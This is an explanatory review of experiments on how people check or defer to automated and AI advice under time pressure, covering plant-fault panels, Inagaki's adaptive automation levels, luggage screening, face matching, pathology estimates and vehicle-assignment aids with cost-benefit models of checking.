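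Some steps require an exact control setting, which a second program supplied. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The reward fell as the plant drifted further from its target values. The system displayed the setting only if it lay within the range that the influence diagram had produced, and otherwise displayed only the range. This safeguard catches some bad settings, but both programs depend on readings from the same plant, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

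The operator clicked a button to acknowledge a recommendation and then carried it out by hand.

### Quicker recoveries with similar outcomes

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared the third and fourth groups, which differed only in the AI panel, in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. They report 47 participants, but their group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48.

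People with the AI system acted sooner, recovered the plant faster and had fewer alarms. Their settings were closer to those in the written procedure, and they reported a lower workload. But the consequences, which ranged from a safe plant to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group also scored higher on "overall performance", but the researchers derived that score from recovery time, so it isn't a separate benefit. The researchers don't say which differences between the groups are statistically significant.

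Some of the extra speed may have come from earlier warning, which can help people respond to a fault sooner without improving their decisions. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), by the same team, mentions that the AI group received suggestions early enough for the experimenters to ask their first question in the second minute, while many other participants heard theirs at around the sixth.

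Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract and conclusion that the AI system increased situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. In their results and discussion, however, they report that it was lower in the AI group. The results section is the better guide, since the AI group scored lower on both measures, a questionnaire and the experimenters' ratings of answers that participants gave during the task. But the comparison is shaky. The experimenters asked the AI group partly about the AI's suggestions, so the two groups did not answer the same questions. The paper also prints a formula for the questionnaire in which a lower score would mean less demand on a person's attention, which would be a benefit. It would be unwise to conclude from this experiment that the advice either improved or damaged people's understanding of the plant.

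When alarms multiplied in the third scenario, the AI group became less accurate and reported a heavier workload. The recommended setting kept rising and falling, so participants who followed it had to adjust constantly while dealing with everything else. Participants also found it hard to ignore the other alarms. The supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but Amazu and colleagues report that nobody in any group concentrated on it alone.

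### Following the advice or checking it

None of this shows whether people checked the recommendations. Eye-tracking records from 17 participants suggest that those with the AI panel looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures. The AI group also opened fewer detailed plant diagrams. They may have been checking less, but they also had fewer alarms to investigate. An eye tracker can record that someone looked at a pressure reading, but not whether they compared it with the AI's diagnosis.

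Participants who thought it important to validate the AI's suggestions tended to open more plant diagrams and to have longer eye fixations. This correlation is the closest thing to evidence of checking. It is consistent with people acting on a belief that advice needs checking, but it doesn't show whether they opened any diagram to check a particular recommendation.

Abbas and colleagues also compared a few individuals. One used both the AI's advice and the on-screen procedures, which was the closest behavior to checking. This person took longer to recover the plant than someone who followed the AI's steps and exact settings, and had more alarms and worse consequences. This isn't evidence against checking, because the comparison involves only two people and the researchers treated the AI's advice as optimal throughout.

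Participants who stayed closer to the suggested settings recovered faster, but this does not show that they checked the suggestions. The suggestions were good, so following them without checking would have worked just as well.

Trust ratings don't reliably show what operators did during a fault. One participant ignored the AI, relied on the procedures and failed, then gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. The researchers suspect that this person decided afterward that the AI's advice would have worked. If so, the rating reflected regret about the outcome rather than the participant's behavior during the fault.

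The experimenters' observations are more informative about time pressure. Amazu and colleagues saw many people in the AI group rely on the on-screen procedures instead of the AI. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure properly. This suggests that a shortage of time can push people from slower guidance to faster guidance, but the researchers don't say how many people switched or whether they then checked the AI's advice.

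Others tried to follow the AI panel and the procedures at once, became confused, thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. The panel largely repeated the procedures in a shorter form, so an apparent conflict was weak evidence that the AI was wrong. In the terms of the rule, a hurried comparison had a high f because it led people to reject good advice. Opening a procedure tests the AI's diagnosis only if the operator carries out the procedure's troubleshooting steps. Finding that the list of actions matches the panel is much less useful.

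### From students to licensed operators

A licensed operator might check more than these students because she knows which readings distinguish one fault from another, or less after years in which the control system has been right. The Torino results on experience are mixed. Among the participants Abbas and colleagues examined closely, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures. Across all participants, however, those more familiar with control rooms used the AI's suggestions more and found them more helpful. Most people in both analyses were students, so these differences are between slightly and moderately informed novices.

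Research on nuclear plants can have the same limitation. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues on an aid that helps operators identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The aid reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators. Neither this experiment nor the Torino work directly measures how often licensed nuclear or chemical operators check a computer's advice.

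Accident investigations show some of the conditions in which professionals would have to check automated recommendations. Amazu and colleagues cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, where investigators found outdated procedures, frequent false alarms and operators who had not followed standard procedures correctly. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, overlapping displays hid some critical alarms. An operator who compares good advice with an outdated procedure may reject it, and one who can't see the relevant alarm may have nothing to compare the advice with. A check that works in a simulator with current procedures and clear displays could be much weaker in plants like these.

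### Acting without approval

The wavering setting in the third scenario raises a more basic problem. It makes little sense to ask an operator to check advice, even good advice, that changes faster than she can carry it out. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the system either control the plant itself or leave such situations to the operator. In their proposed industrial version, the system would still need the operator's confirmation before taking over.

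Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argues that even this confirmation can take too long. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, uses a ten-level scale of automation by Thomas Sheridan, to which he and his colleagues added a level. These are the levels that matter most here:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action |
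| 5 | Carries out the action if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries out the action unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out at once |
| 7 | Carries out the action, then informs the operator |

The Torino system worked at level 4. Inagaki wants the level to change with the situation, an approach called adaptive automation. The operator would usually make the final decision, but the computer could make it when safety required an immediate response. Inagaki bases this on mathematical models in which a system may need level 6 or higher to be safe. He also studied adaptive automation with Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh in a 2000 article on trust and self-confidence during urgent faults.

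Inagaki's clearest example is an engine failure during takeoff. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed and continue otherwise. Inagaki argues that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below that speed. The computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached it and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these two cases, who should decide depends on the situation.

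Suppose a computer proposes 100 emergency actions in a plant and five are wrong. Suppose also that a wrong action does as much harm as a correct one taken too late, and that the operator never rejects correct advice.

If the computer acts alone, its five errors lead to five harmful outcomes. If it needs the operator's approval, she may catch four of the errors but respond too late to ten of the 95 sound proposals, for a total of 11 harmful outcomes. If she is late for only two, the total is three, and approval is safer than letting the computer act alone. With a veto, her silence no longer blocks a sound action. If she still catches four errors, the only harmful outcomes are the error she misses and any sound actions that the waiting period makes too late. The computer should therefore skip the veto only if waiting would spoil more than four of the 95 sound actions.

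Whether the computer should act automatically depends on how reliable it is, how quickly the fault develops, and how often operators respond late. A computer that makes mistakes more often than a careful operator may still be the better choice if the operator can't finish checking in time.

### Surprise, error and the missing alert

Inagaki accepts that automatic action can confuse people. He describes a 1994 test flight at Toulouse in which the crew reduced one engine of an Airbus A330 to idle to simulate a failure. The autopilot had already calculated a climb based on two working engines, and it kept raising the nose to follow that climb. The pilots could tell that something was wrong but not what the autopilot was doing or why. The captain disconnected the autopilot too late to regain control.

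Level 6.5 is meant to prevent such surprises without delaying the action. It would probably help when an operator only needs to know that the computer has closed a valve. At Toulouse, though, an announcement that the aircraft was levelling off at its chosen altitude would not have revealed that the calculation assumed two engines. To spot that mistake, the crew would have needed to know the reason for the manoeuvre and have time to think about it, and level 6.5 leaves little time.

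Inagaki adds the condition that the operator should have approved this kind of life-saving action beforehand. His example is a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot responded to a ground warning by pulling up and applying full thrust, but forgot that the speed brakes were still extended. Inagaki thinks automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and a pilot would hardly object to it in advance, since nobody wants full thrust and speed brakes together. Prior approval is much harder to give for a fault that nobody has foreseen, and Inagaki says that systems keep human operators mainly because designers can't anticipate every event. His proposal is therefore most convincing for a short list of emergencies that instruments can identify clearly.

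The Torino researchers have a less clear-cut trigger in mind: the system could offer to take over when a model predicts that the operator is heading for failure. They trained the model to recognise this from plant data, alarms and button presses, and report 95.8% accuracy in the third scenario. But they identified the model's "failure" state by comparing its output with the participants who had failed, so its accuracy with new operators is uncertain. Inagaki warns that, at some levels of automation, a system that takes over in response to measured workload or performance can cause surprises.

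Operators may also resist automation that overrules them. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, found that people's trust fell when the automation made a mistake, but also when they disagreed with it and it was right. When it acted without letting them intervene, their trust held up if it was completely reliable. If it was highly but not perfectly reliable, as real plant automation is, they tended to trust it less. Plant operators will therefore probably lose some trust in automatic action even where it makes the plant safer. Trust ratings can't show whether they would go as far as switching it off.

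A driving experiment shows why Inagaki doesn't want to rely on warnings alone. In *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005) had 20 students use a simulated cruise control that followed the car ahead but could not brake hard enough in an emergency. Before alerts were introduced, the students took an average of 1.62 seconds to brake. After seven trials with correct alerts, they took 1.29 seconds. When the system then failed to issue an alert, they took 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than before they had alerts.

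The missed alert changed how the students used the system. Beforehand, 15 of 27 comments described using the alerts to judge the situation. Afterwards, only six of 28 did, while 20 described judging the road for themselves and using the alerts as a supplement or confirmation. Half of the students met a second missed alert in the next trial and braked after 1.73 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds for the first. However, ratings of trust in the alerts recovered quickly, and Inagaki and colleagues doubt that the extra vigilance would last.

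They conclude that cars need a technical backup, such as automatic braking. One design would brake if the driver did not respond to an alert within two seconds (level 6), and another would brake at the moment of the alert (level 6.5). At 36 km/h, a car travels 20 metres in those two seconds, so the delay could determine whether it stops in time.

Both designs begin when the system recognises that the car ahead is braking hard, so they would help a driver who reacts slowly to a correct alert. If the system misses the danger, as it did in the experiment, it will neither warn the driver nor brake. Only a separate sensor or a driver who is still watching the road can protect against that failure. The same applies in a plant when the control system fails to detect a fault and the operator is relying on it.

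## Image inspection under a time limit

Most of the experiments on icing advice and plant faults did not vary how much time people had, but researchers who study image inspection can set the time limit directly. They show people a picture for a few seconds, ask whether it contains a target, and compare their answers with and without an aid.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task, with an aid whose reliability was either high or low. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid than people who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This greater dependence raised the combined performance of the person and the aid when the aid was highly reliable, but lowered it when reliability was low.

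The benefit is surprising because time pressure usually makes people worse at finding things. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, explain how it arose in a related experiment by Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendations, and they did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply, and they did as well as the aid or better. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could cure people's tendency to depend too little on very good aids.

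### How hurry could help

A simple model shows when this can happen. Suppose a person's final answer is the aid's in a share w of cases and her own in the rest. If the aid is right with probability r and she is right with probability h, their joint accuracy is

w·r + (1 − w)·h

Now suppose that hurry raises the share to w′ and lowers her own accuracy to h′. Joint accuracy changes by

(w′ − w)(r − h) − (1 − w′)(h − h′)

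The first term is the gain from leaving more decisions to the aid, which is positive only if the aid is better than she is. The second is the loss from her poorer judgement in the cases she still decides herself.

Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and an operator with no time pressure is right 85% of the time. If she follows the aid in half of all cases, their joint accuracy is 90%. If time pressure cuts her own accuracy to 70% but leads her to follow the aid in 90% of cases, joint accuracy rises to 92.5%. With an aid that is right only 80% of the time, the same changes lower joint accuracy from 82.5% to 79%.

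Tunstall and Rice found that the benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find, as the model predicts, because a person who rarely misses a target has little to gain from the aid. If the person in the example were right 94% of the time with enough time and 90% when hurried, joint accuracy with the better aid would be 94.5% in both cases.

The model assumes that the operator is as likely to follow the aid when it is wrong as when it is right. Joint accuracy then always lies between the operator's accuracy and the aid's. If Rice and Keller's participants really did better than their aid, they must have had some ability to pick out its errors.

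### Luggage screening with less favourable results

Time pressure did not improve the joint performance of people and automated aids in two later experiments on luggage screening. People inspected X-ray images for 4.5 or 9 seconds, either alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. In one experiment, the advice came before the inspection, and the shorter limit lowered performance with or without an aid. In the other, the advice came after the inspection but before the final answer, and the shorter limit lowered performance only for people without an aid. In both experiments, joint performance was mostly below what the aid would have achieved alone.

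Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) studied a similar task in more detail in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. They analysed the answers of 45 people with no screening experience. One group had 5 seconds for each image and the other had 10. Everyone screened 120 images with an aid and 120 without, and half of the images contained a gun or a knife. The aid labelled each image "no threat" or "threat item" before it appeared, and was right 85% of the time.

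The hurried group answered correctly for 83.7% of the images, compared with 90.4% in the other group. People did slightly worse with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). The shorter limit did not make people depend more on the aid on any of the measures.

Rieger and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from the drone experiments. Those experiments imposed much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The luggage aid was also less accurate than people working alone, so they had little reason to rely on it.

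The point about accuracy fits the group with 10 seconds better than the group with 5. Rieger and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how well someone tells images with a weapon from images without one, regardless of how readily they report a weapon. The aid scored 2.59, while the 10-second group averaged 2.81 and the 5-second group averaged 1.96. The 5-second group could therefore have gained from using the aid well, but did not.

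To do so, they would have had to treat the aid's clearances and flags differently. In each block of 60 images, the aid missed one weapon among the 23 images it cleared (96% correct) and raised eight false alarms among the 37 it flagged (78% correct). A person short of time could have accepted most clearances quickly and kept more time for the flagged images. The participants had little chance to discover this difference in accuracy because they saw only an overall score after each block.

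The percentages also depend on how many bags contain a weapon. If one bag in 1,000 contained a weapon instead of one in two, only one in 275 flags from an aid with the same error rates would be correct, while nearly every clearance would be. So the experiment can't show how much airport screeners should depend on such an aid.

Time pressure mainly caused people to miss weapons. The hurried group's accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower on images with a weapon and 4.0 points lower on images without one. The scoring may have contributed to this difference, because unanswered images counted as "no threat", so running out of time on an image with a weapon was scored as a miss.

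### How much of the image people looked at

Rieger and colleagues also measured how much of each image participants searched. The image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants used the mouse to move a small window over it, which revealed about 6% of the display at a time, and the computer recorded the share they uncovered.

When the bag held no weapon, people with a 5-second limit gave up after uncovering less of the image than people with more time. When it held one, they uncovered about as much but moved faster and missed more weapons. As in AutoCAMS, some people evidently looked at the evidence without taking it in.

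With the aid's advice, people also stopped searching sooner on bags without a weapon, which was sensible because the aid had correctly cleared most of those bags. This reduction was no larger under the 5-second limit than under the 10-second one, and people searched less under the shorter limit whether or not they had the aid. Similarly, Mosier and colleagues (2007) found that time pressure shortened pilots' searches equally after automated and other cues.

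Time pressure also affected where people found weapons. Rieger and colleagues placed 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. People with 10 seconds were equally accurate wherever the weapon was, but people with 5 seconds were 4.8 points more accurate when it was in the usual quarter. Hurried checks are therefore least effective in unusual cases. If the aid is also poor at unusual cases, the person and the aid will tend to get the same cases wrong.

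In Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, the same method produced a different result.

Rieger and Manzey had participants search for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure lowered sensitivity when participants worked alone, but not when they had the aid. Participants searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid, and the researchers conclude that participants followed the aid's advice without checking it thoroughly.

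Less checking did no measurable harm here because the aid was very good. Joint sensitivity was still always lower than the aid's own, so people must have rejected enough good advice to outweigh any errors they caught, as in the earlier example of a check that does more harm than good.

### Looking first and seeing the advice afterwards

The luggage experiments suggest that the order of inspection and advice matters. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) put inspection first, the order that had protected people in those experiments. They asked 129 adults, recruited online, whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw a facial recognition system's verdict and then gave a final answer. The system was correct on 92.3% of the pairs,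 and the researchers told participants this.

The share of correct first answers can be calculated from the published averages. The last column uses the model above to estimate w, the share of cases in which people in effect took the system's answer.

| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain in points | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 50% |
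| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 51% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 49% |

The system helped most when people had least time. Hua and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance, since people changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after two seconds and on 14.8% after ten. But they also point out that hurried people had more wrong answers to change. The estimates of w suggest that these extra errors explain nearly all of the difference. People followed the system about half the time, however long they had to look, and it helped more after two seconds because it replaced worse judgements.

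The system therefore reduced the harm from time pressure, but people still did worse after two seconds than after ten. To do equally well, they would have had to follow the system in about 58% of cases instead of 50%. That increase isn't large, so stronger pressure or a different task could plausibly produce it.

In every condition, people would have done far better by always copying the system. The photographs had disappeared by the time the system's answer appeared, so people could only weigh that answer against their memory of the faces and their confidence in their first answer. When the system was right, they changed 30% of the first answers they had called guesses but only 7% of those they had called definite. Even the definite first answers were right only 74% of the time.

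Hua and colleagues had first run the experiment with easier faces. The effect was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers suspect that people's first answers were already too accurate to improve much. Tunstall and Rice's easy targets also left little room for improvement.

### Advice as a starting point

The face-matching study used only one order. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared two orders, using logic puzzles instead of images. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine earned one point, and a medicine that worked but treated fewer symptoms earned half a point. An AI system recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. It recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time,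 a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw the advice with the puzzle, and others answered first and could then revise. Half of the participants also saw a timer set to the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. It turned red when the time ran out, but people could continue.

| | Without timer | With timer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first: seconds per puzzle | 76 | 41 |
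| Advice first: followed advice that wasn't the best | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first: seconds per puzzle | 79 | 55 |
| Own answer first: followed advice that wasn't the best | 36% | 44% |

Without the timer, the order made no significant difference. With it, people who saw the advice first were faster and accepted more poor advice. Swaroop and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. People who start from the AI's answer need time to move away from it and stop too early when hurried, whereas people who have already reached their own answer start from that.

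But the two groups weren't under equal time pressure. Participants who gave their own answer first had another 20 seconds to revise it, for a recommended limit of up to 80 seconds per puzzle. The extra time may partly explain why they resisted poor advice better.

Accepting more poor advice also lowered the hurried participants' scores only slightly. Under the timer, they averaged 0.74 points per puzzle when the advice came first and 0.76 when they gave their own answer first. The advice-first group worked faster, so it earned about 1.08 points per minute against 0.83, or 30% more. Showing the advice first could be better where cases arrive in a queue and no single mistake is very serious, but points per minute are a poor guide where one bad decision can kill someone.

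The effect of a time limit also depends on which part of the work it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before seeing the advice. Less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, and less time to revise that answer usually reduced it. Perhaps people in a hurry keep whatever answer they already have, whether their own or the machine's. That would explain both Cao's result and Swaroop's, but not the luggage study by Rieger and colleagues, in which people saw the advice first and did not depend on it more when hurried.

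### More reliance and more commission errors

If people follow an aid more often, they should also follow more of its wrong recommendations (commission errors), unless they get better at recognising them. The evidence that commission errors increase is weaker than the evidence that reliance does.

In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, the increase from 41% to 59% was statistically significant, but their measure counted second-best medicines along with wrong ones. A participant could have checked a second-best recommendation, found that it worked, and accepted it without looking for a better one. The published rates combine this mistake with failures to check, so the increase can't be divided between them.

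Hua and colleagues found no significant effect of viewing time on how often people accepted the system's errors. When the system was wrong, the share of right answers fell by 44% with two seconds of viewing time, 45% with five and 31% with ten. The smaller fall at ten seconds suggests that people may make more errors under time pressure, but the system made only two mistakes in each condition, so Hua and colleagues are right not to treat the question as settled.

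Across all viewing times, people gave up about half of their wrong answers when the system was right, but also roughly 40% of their right answers when it was wrong. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at judging when to defer to it.

The way the researchers chose the errors helps to explain this. The underlying algorithm had classified every pair correctly, so they created errors by reversing its output on six pairs that it had placed close to the borderline. Those pairs were also hard for people, whose first answers were right on roughly 45% of them, compared with 67% of the rest. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, d was therefore lowest on the cases where the aid was wrong. Real systems may also tend to fail on difficult images, in which case a human check will catch fewer errors than the person's average accuracy suggests.

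### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Most participants in these experiments were novices, but Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 professionals who examine tissue, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests work only if enough of the sample is tumour. Each participant estimated all 20 images without AI, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

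| Average error in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI seems to have reduced the effect of the countdown, but the difference between the two rows was far from significant (p = 0.46). The experts were more accurate with the AI overall, but some of that improvement could have come from practice, since everyone used it in the second round.

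To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues compared how far an expert moved from the first estimate with how far the final estimate remained from the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would have a reliance score of 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis of the same experiment, reports that average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In a statistical model of the final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure also rose with the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

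Commission errors did not become more frequent with the countdown. The researchers counted an error when an expert first placed a sample on the correct side of 25%, the level that one common genetic test requires, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown.

The extra reliance may still have been harmful. If commission errors had risen in proportion to reliance, they would have gone from 19 cases to about 21, and an experiment of this size could not detect a difference of two.

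The 7% is also a share of all estimates. This error can happen only when the AI is wrong and the expert had been right, so the rate among those cases would be higher. However, some of the 38 experts' reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who misjudge the percentage by 14 points on average will sometimes cross the 25% line when they estimate the same image again two weeks later. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

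In these cases, the average estimate was 19.4 points from the truth without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe. They may be right, but each average comes from 19 cases whose errors varied widely. The difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so chance could easily have produced it.

The AI's effect on decisions was less favourable than its effect on average error. It moved experts' estimates across the 25% threshold to the correct side 29 times and to the wrong side 38 times. Small improvements on many samples can reduce the average error while a few large mistakes near a threshold change which test a patient gets.

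Experts with longer experience relied on the AI less. The estimated gap between those with under 5 years of experience and those with over 15 was 0.18 on the reliance scale, though only two participants were in the least experienced group. Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI a little less. Those who were confident after seeing its advice relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with the AI reassured them.

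### Why the experiments disagree

The difference in skill between the person and the aid explains part of the disagreement among these results. Time pressure can improve their joint performance only when the aid is clearly better than the person, and the luggage aid that was right 85% of the time was not. But the difference in skill cannot be the whole explanation, because time pressure did not improve performance in the other luggage experiments, even with a highly reliable aid.

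The severity of the limit may matter more. The hurried luggage screeners in Rieger and colleagues' study had 5 seconds per image but took an average of 3.2 seconds on those they answered correctly, so most of them evidently had time to form their own opinion. Someone with a much shorter limit may know that she is guessing, and the face-matching results show that people readily abandon guesses. A moderate limit could therefore worsen people's judgement without making them defer to the automation, while a severe one makes them defer almost completely.

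Suppose again that the aid in the model is right 95% of the time, and that an unhurried person is right 85% of the time and follows the aid in half of all cases (w = 50%), so their joint accuracy is 90%. A moderate time limit might lower the person's accuracy to 75% and raise w only to 55%, which gives a joint accuracy of 86%. A severe limit might lower the person's accuracy to 55%, little better than chance, and raise w to 95%, which gives 93%. On these assumptions, joint accuracy would first fall and then rise as the limit became shorter.

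No experiment described here has tested this with the same task and aid across a wide range of time limits. The face-matching study came closest, with three viewing times, but its participants had unlimited time to consider the advice. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports that a shorter limit also made people's use of an aid less accurate in mission planning.

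Habits formed under time pressure could also hide its effect. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, and the timer had no significant effect on how often they accepted poor advice. The effect appeared only when separate groups worked with and without a timer. The pathologists and the face-matchers all worked under every time limit, so those experiments may understate the effect of time pressure. However, Rieger and colleagues used separate groups and still found no greater dependence on the aid.

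Even if severe time pressure improves joint performance, letting the aid decide alone would work better when people add only mistaken rejections of its recommendations. In the model, the hurried person and the aid together reach 93%, while the aid alone reaches 95%. Keeping the person makes sense only if she can recognise some of the aid's errors.

Some people seem able to benefit from AI advice even under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into those who accepted more poor advice and those who accepted less. With the timer running, the half who accepted less scored higher than both the AI alone and people working without it. Sorting people by how often they copy mistakes will always produce some difference in scores, but the result largely held when the researchers sorted participants by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the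 last ten.

The order of advice also affected the two halves differently in a group that received both orders at random. On hard puzzles under the timer, answering before seeing the advice raised the less sceptical half's scores from 55% to 70%. The more sceptical half scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first.

Another option is to keep the person's judgement separate from the algorithm's. Hua and colleagues cite earlier face-matching research in which people and algorithms judged the same pairs independently and a statistical formula combined their answers. The combined answers were more accurate than those of either alone. With this method, a person doesn't have to decide in the last second or two whether to accept the algorithm's answer.

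## Assigning uncrewed vehicles when a check costs money

In the face-matching task, the photographs disappeared before the system gave its answer. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia use a task in which the evidence stays on the screen beside the advice, so participants can work through it to find out whether the advice is right. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version. In each mission, two uncrewed vehicles can travel to a search area, and the participant must send the better one. The aid recommends one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. Rejecting Plan A means choosing Plan B, so the task can measure checking but leaves almost no room for exploration.

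### One mission with rain on the route

Each vehicle has three scores: the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it would use. Lower scores are better. For each mission, the participant also sees weights for how much each score matters. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's score only if they lie on its path.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the mission follows the rules of the task:

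| | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 80% | 20 | 24 |
| Discoverability | 10% | 15 | 12 |
| Fuel consumption | 10% | 18 | 21 |

Time matters most in this mission, and the participant should send vehicle 2. Vehicle 1 looks faster, but a rain symbol on its path adds 7 to its time score, bringing it to 27. The aid wrongly recommends vehicle 1 if it leaves out the rain or adds only 2 for it. Other missions are harder because two scores have equal weight and the participant has to compare the vehicles on both.

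With low transparency, the participant sees how the aid ranks the three scores by importance. With high transparency, she also sees which vehicle the aid rates as better on each score, and a bar chart showing how it calculated the scores. In this mission, the bar for vehicle 1's time would show 20, with no rain symbol above it.

Participants can detect the error from that gap only by comparing the chart with the map, because the aid's reasons look consistent on the chart alone. Not every gap matters, since missing a condition that affects only fuel would usually leave the recommendation unchanged. The researchers included such harmless errors so that participants wouldn't reject the advice as soon as they spotted any mistake.

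### Buying a check

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants also chose vehicles with the help of an imperfect aid, but had to pay a financial penalty if they wanted to check its advice with a calculator. The researchers varied how much money depended on each decision, and gave some participants a more transparent aid than others.

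When more money was at stake, participants checked more often, were more likely to reject wrong advice, and reported a higher workload. By contrast, people in Skitka's written scenarios had no way to seek more evidence, and danger pushed them towards whichever action seemed safer. The extra checks in this study probably explain some of the extra rejections, though participants may also have studied the map more carefully when a mistake would be expensive.

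Under the expected-value rule, it can make sense to check only some decisions. Suppose the aid is wrong one time in five, the calculator always exposes an error and never overturns good advice, and using it costs 4 cents. If a wrong decision loses 10 cents, a check is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents, so the participant should not pay for it. If a wrong decision loses 50 cents, the check is worth 10 cents and she should pay.

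Charging a fee also lets researchers calculate whether a check was worth buying, provided that mistakes have a price too. The AutoCAMS experiments never specified how much harm a wrong repair did. Researchers still have to allow for what the participant already knows. Someone who has worked out the answer from the map has no reason to pay for the calculator, so not using it doesn't prove that she skipped the check.

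### When less checking is a good sign

Participants with the more transparent aid used the calculator less. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload was about the same. Higher stakes normally made people take longer to decide, but this slowdown disappeared with the transparent aid. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking and the faster decisions as benefits.

They would be benefits if the display let participants catch the aid's errors without the calculator. Suppose a participant in the 50-cent example catches three quarters of the errors by comparing the display with the map. Out of 100 recommendations, 20 are wrong and she catches 15 of them. The other five are among the 85 recommendations that look sound to her, so each of those has a 5.9% chance of being wrong. Checking one with the calculator is now worth 0.059 × 50 = 2.9 cents, less than the 4-cent price. If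 she stops using the calculator, she makes five mistakes in 100 missions and loses an average of 2.5 cents per mission, compared with the 4 cents she would have spent per mission by buying every check.

Another participant may see the same tidy bars and feel that they justify the aid's recommendation. She doesn't look at the map, so the chance of an error is still 20% and the calculator is still worth 10 cents to her. But she also stops paying for it, so she and the first participant look the same in a record of calculator use.

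Overall accuracy can't settle the question either, because most of the advice is right. If an aid is right 80% of the time, accepting 92% of its good recommendations instead of 88% adds 3.2 points to accuracy, enough to offset a fall from 70% to 54% in the share of wrong recommendations that people reject. The most useful figure would be how often people reject wrong advice when they haven't used the calculator, at each level of transparency.

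Later results from the same task suggest that both explanations are partly right. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments that compared high with low transparency. High transparency made people faster and reduced their workload. It also made them better at telling right advice from wrong, which blind trust would not do, but they improved by accepting more of the good advice. They did not reliably reject more of the bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid in general.

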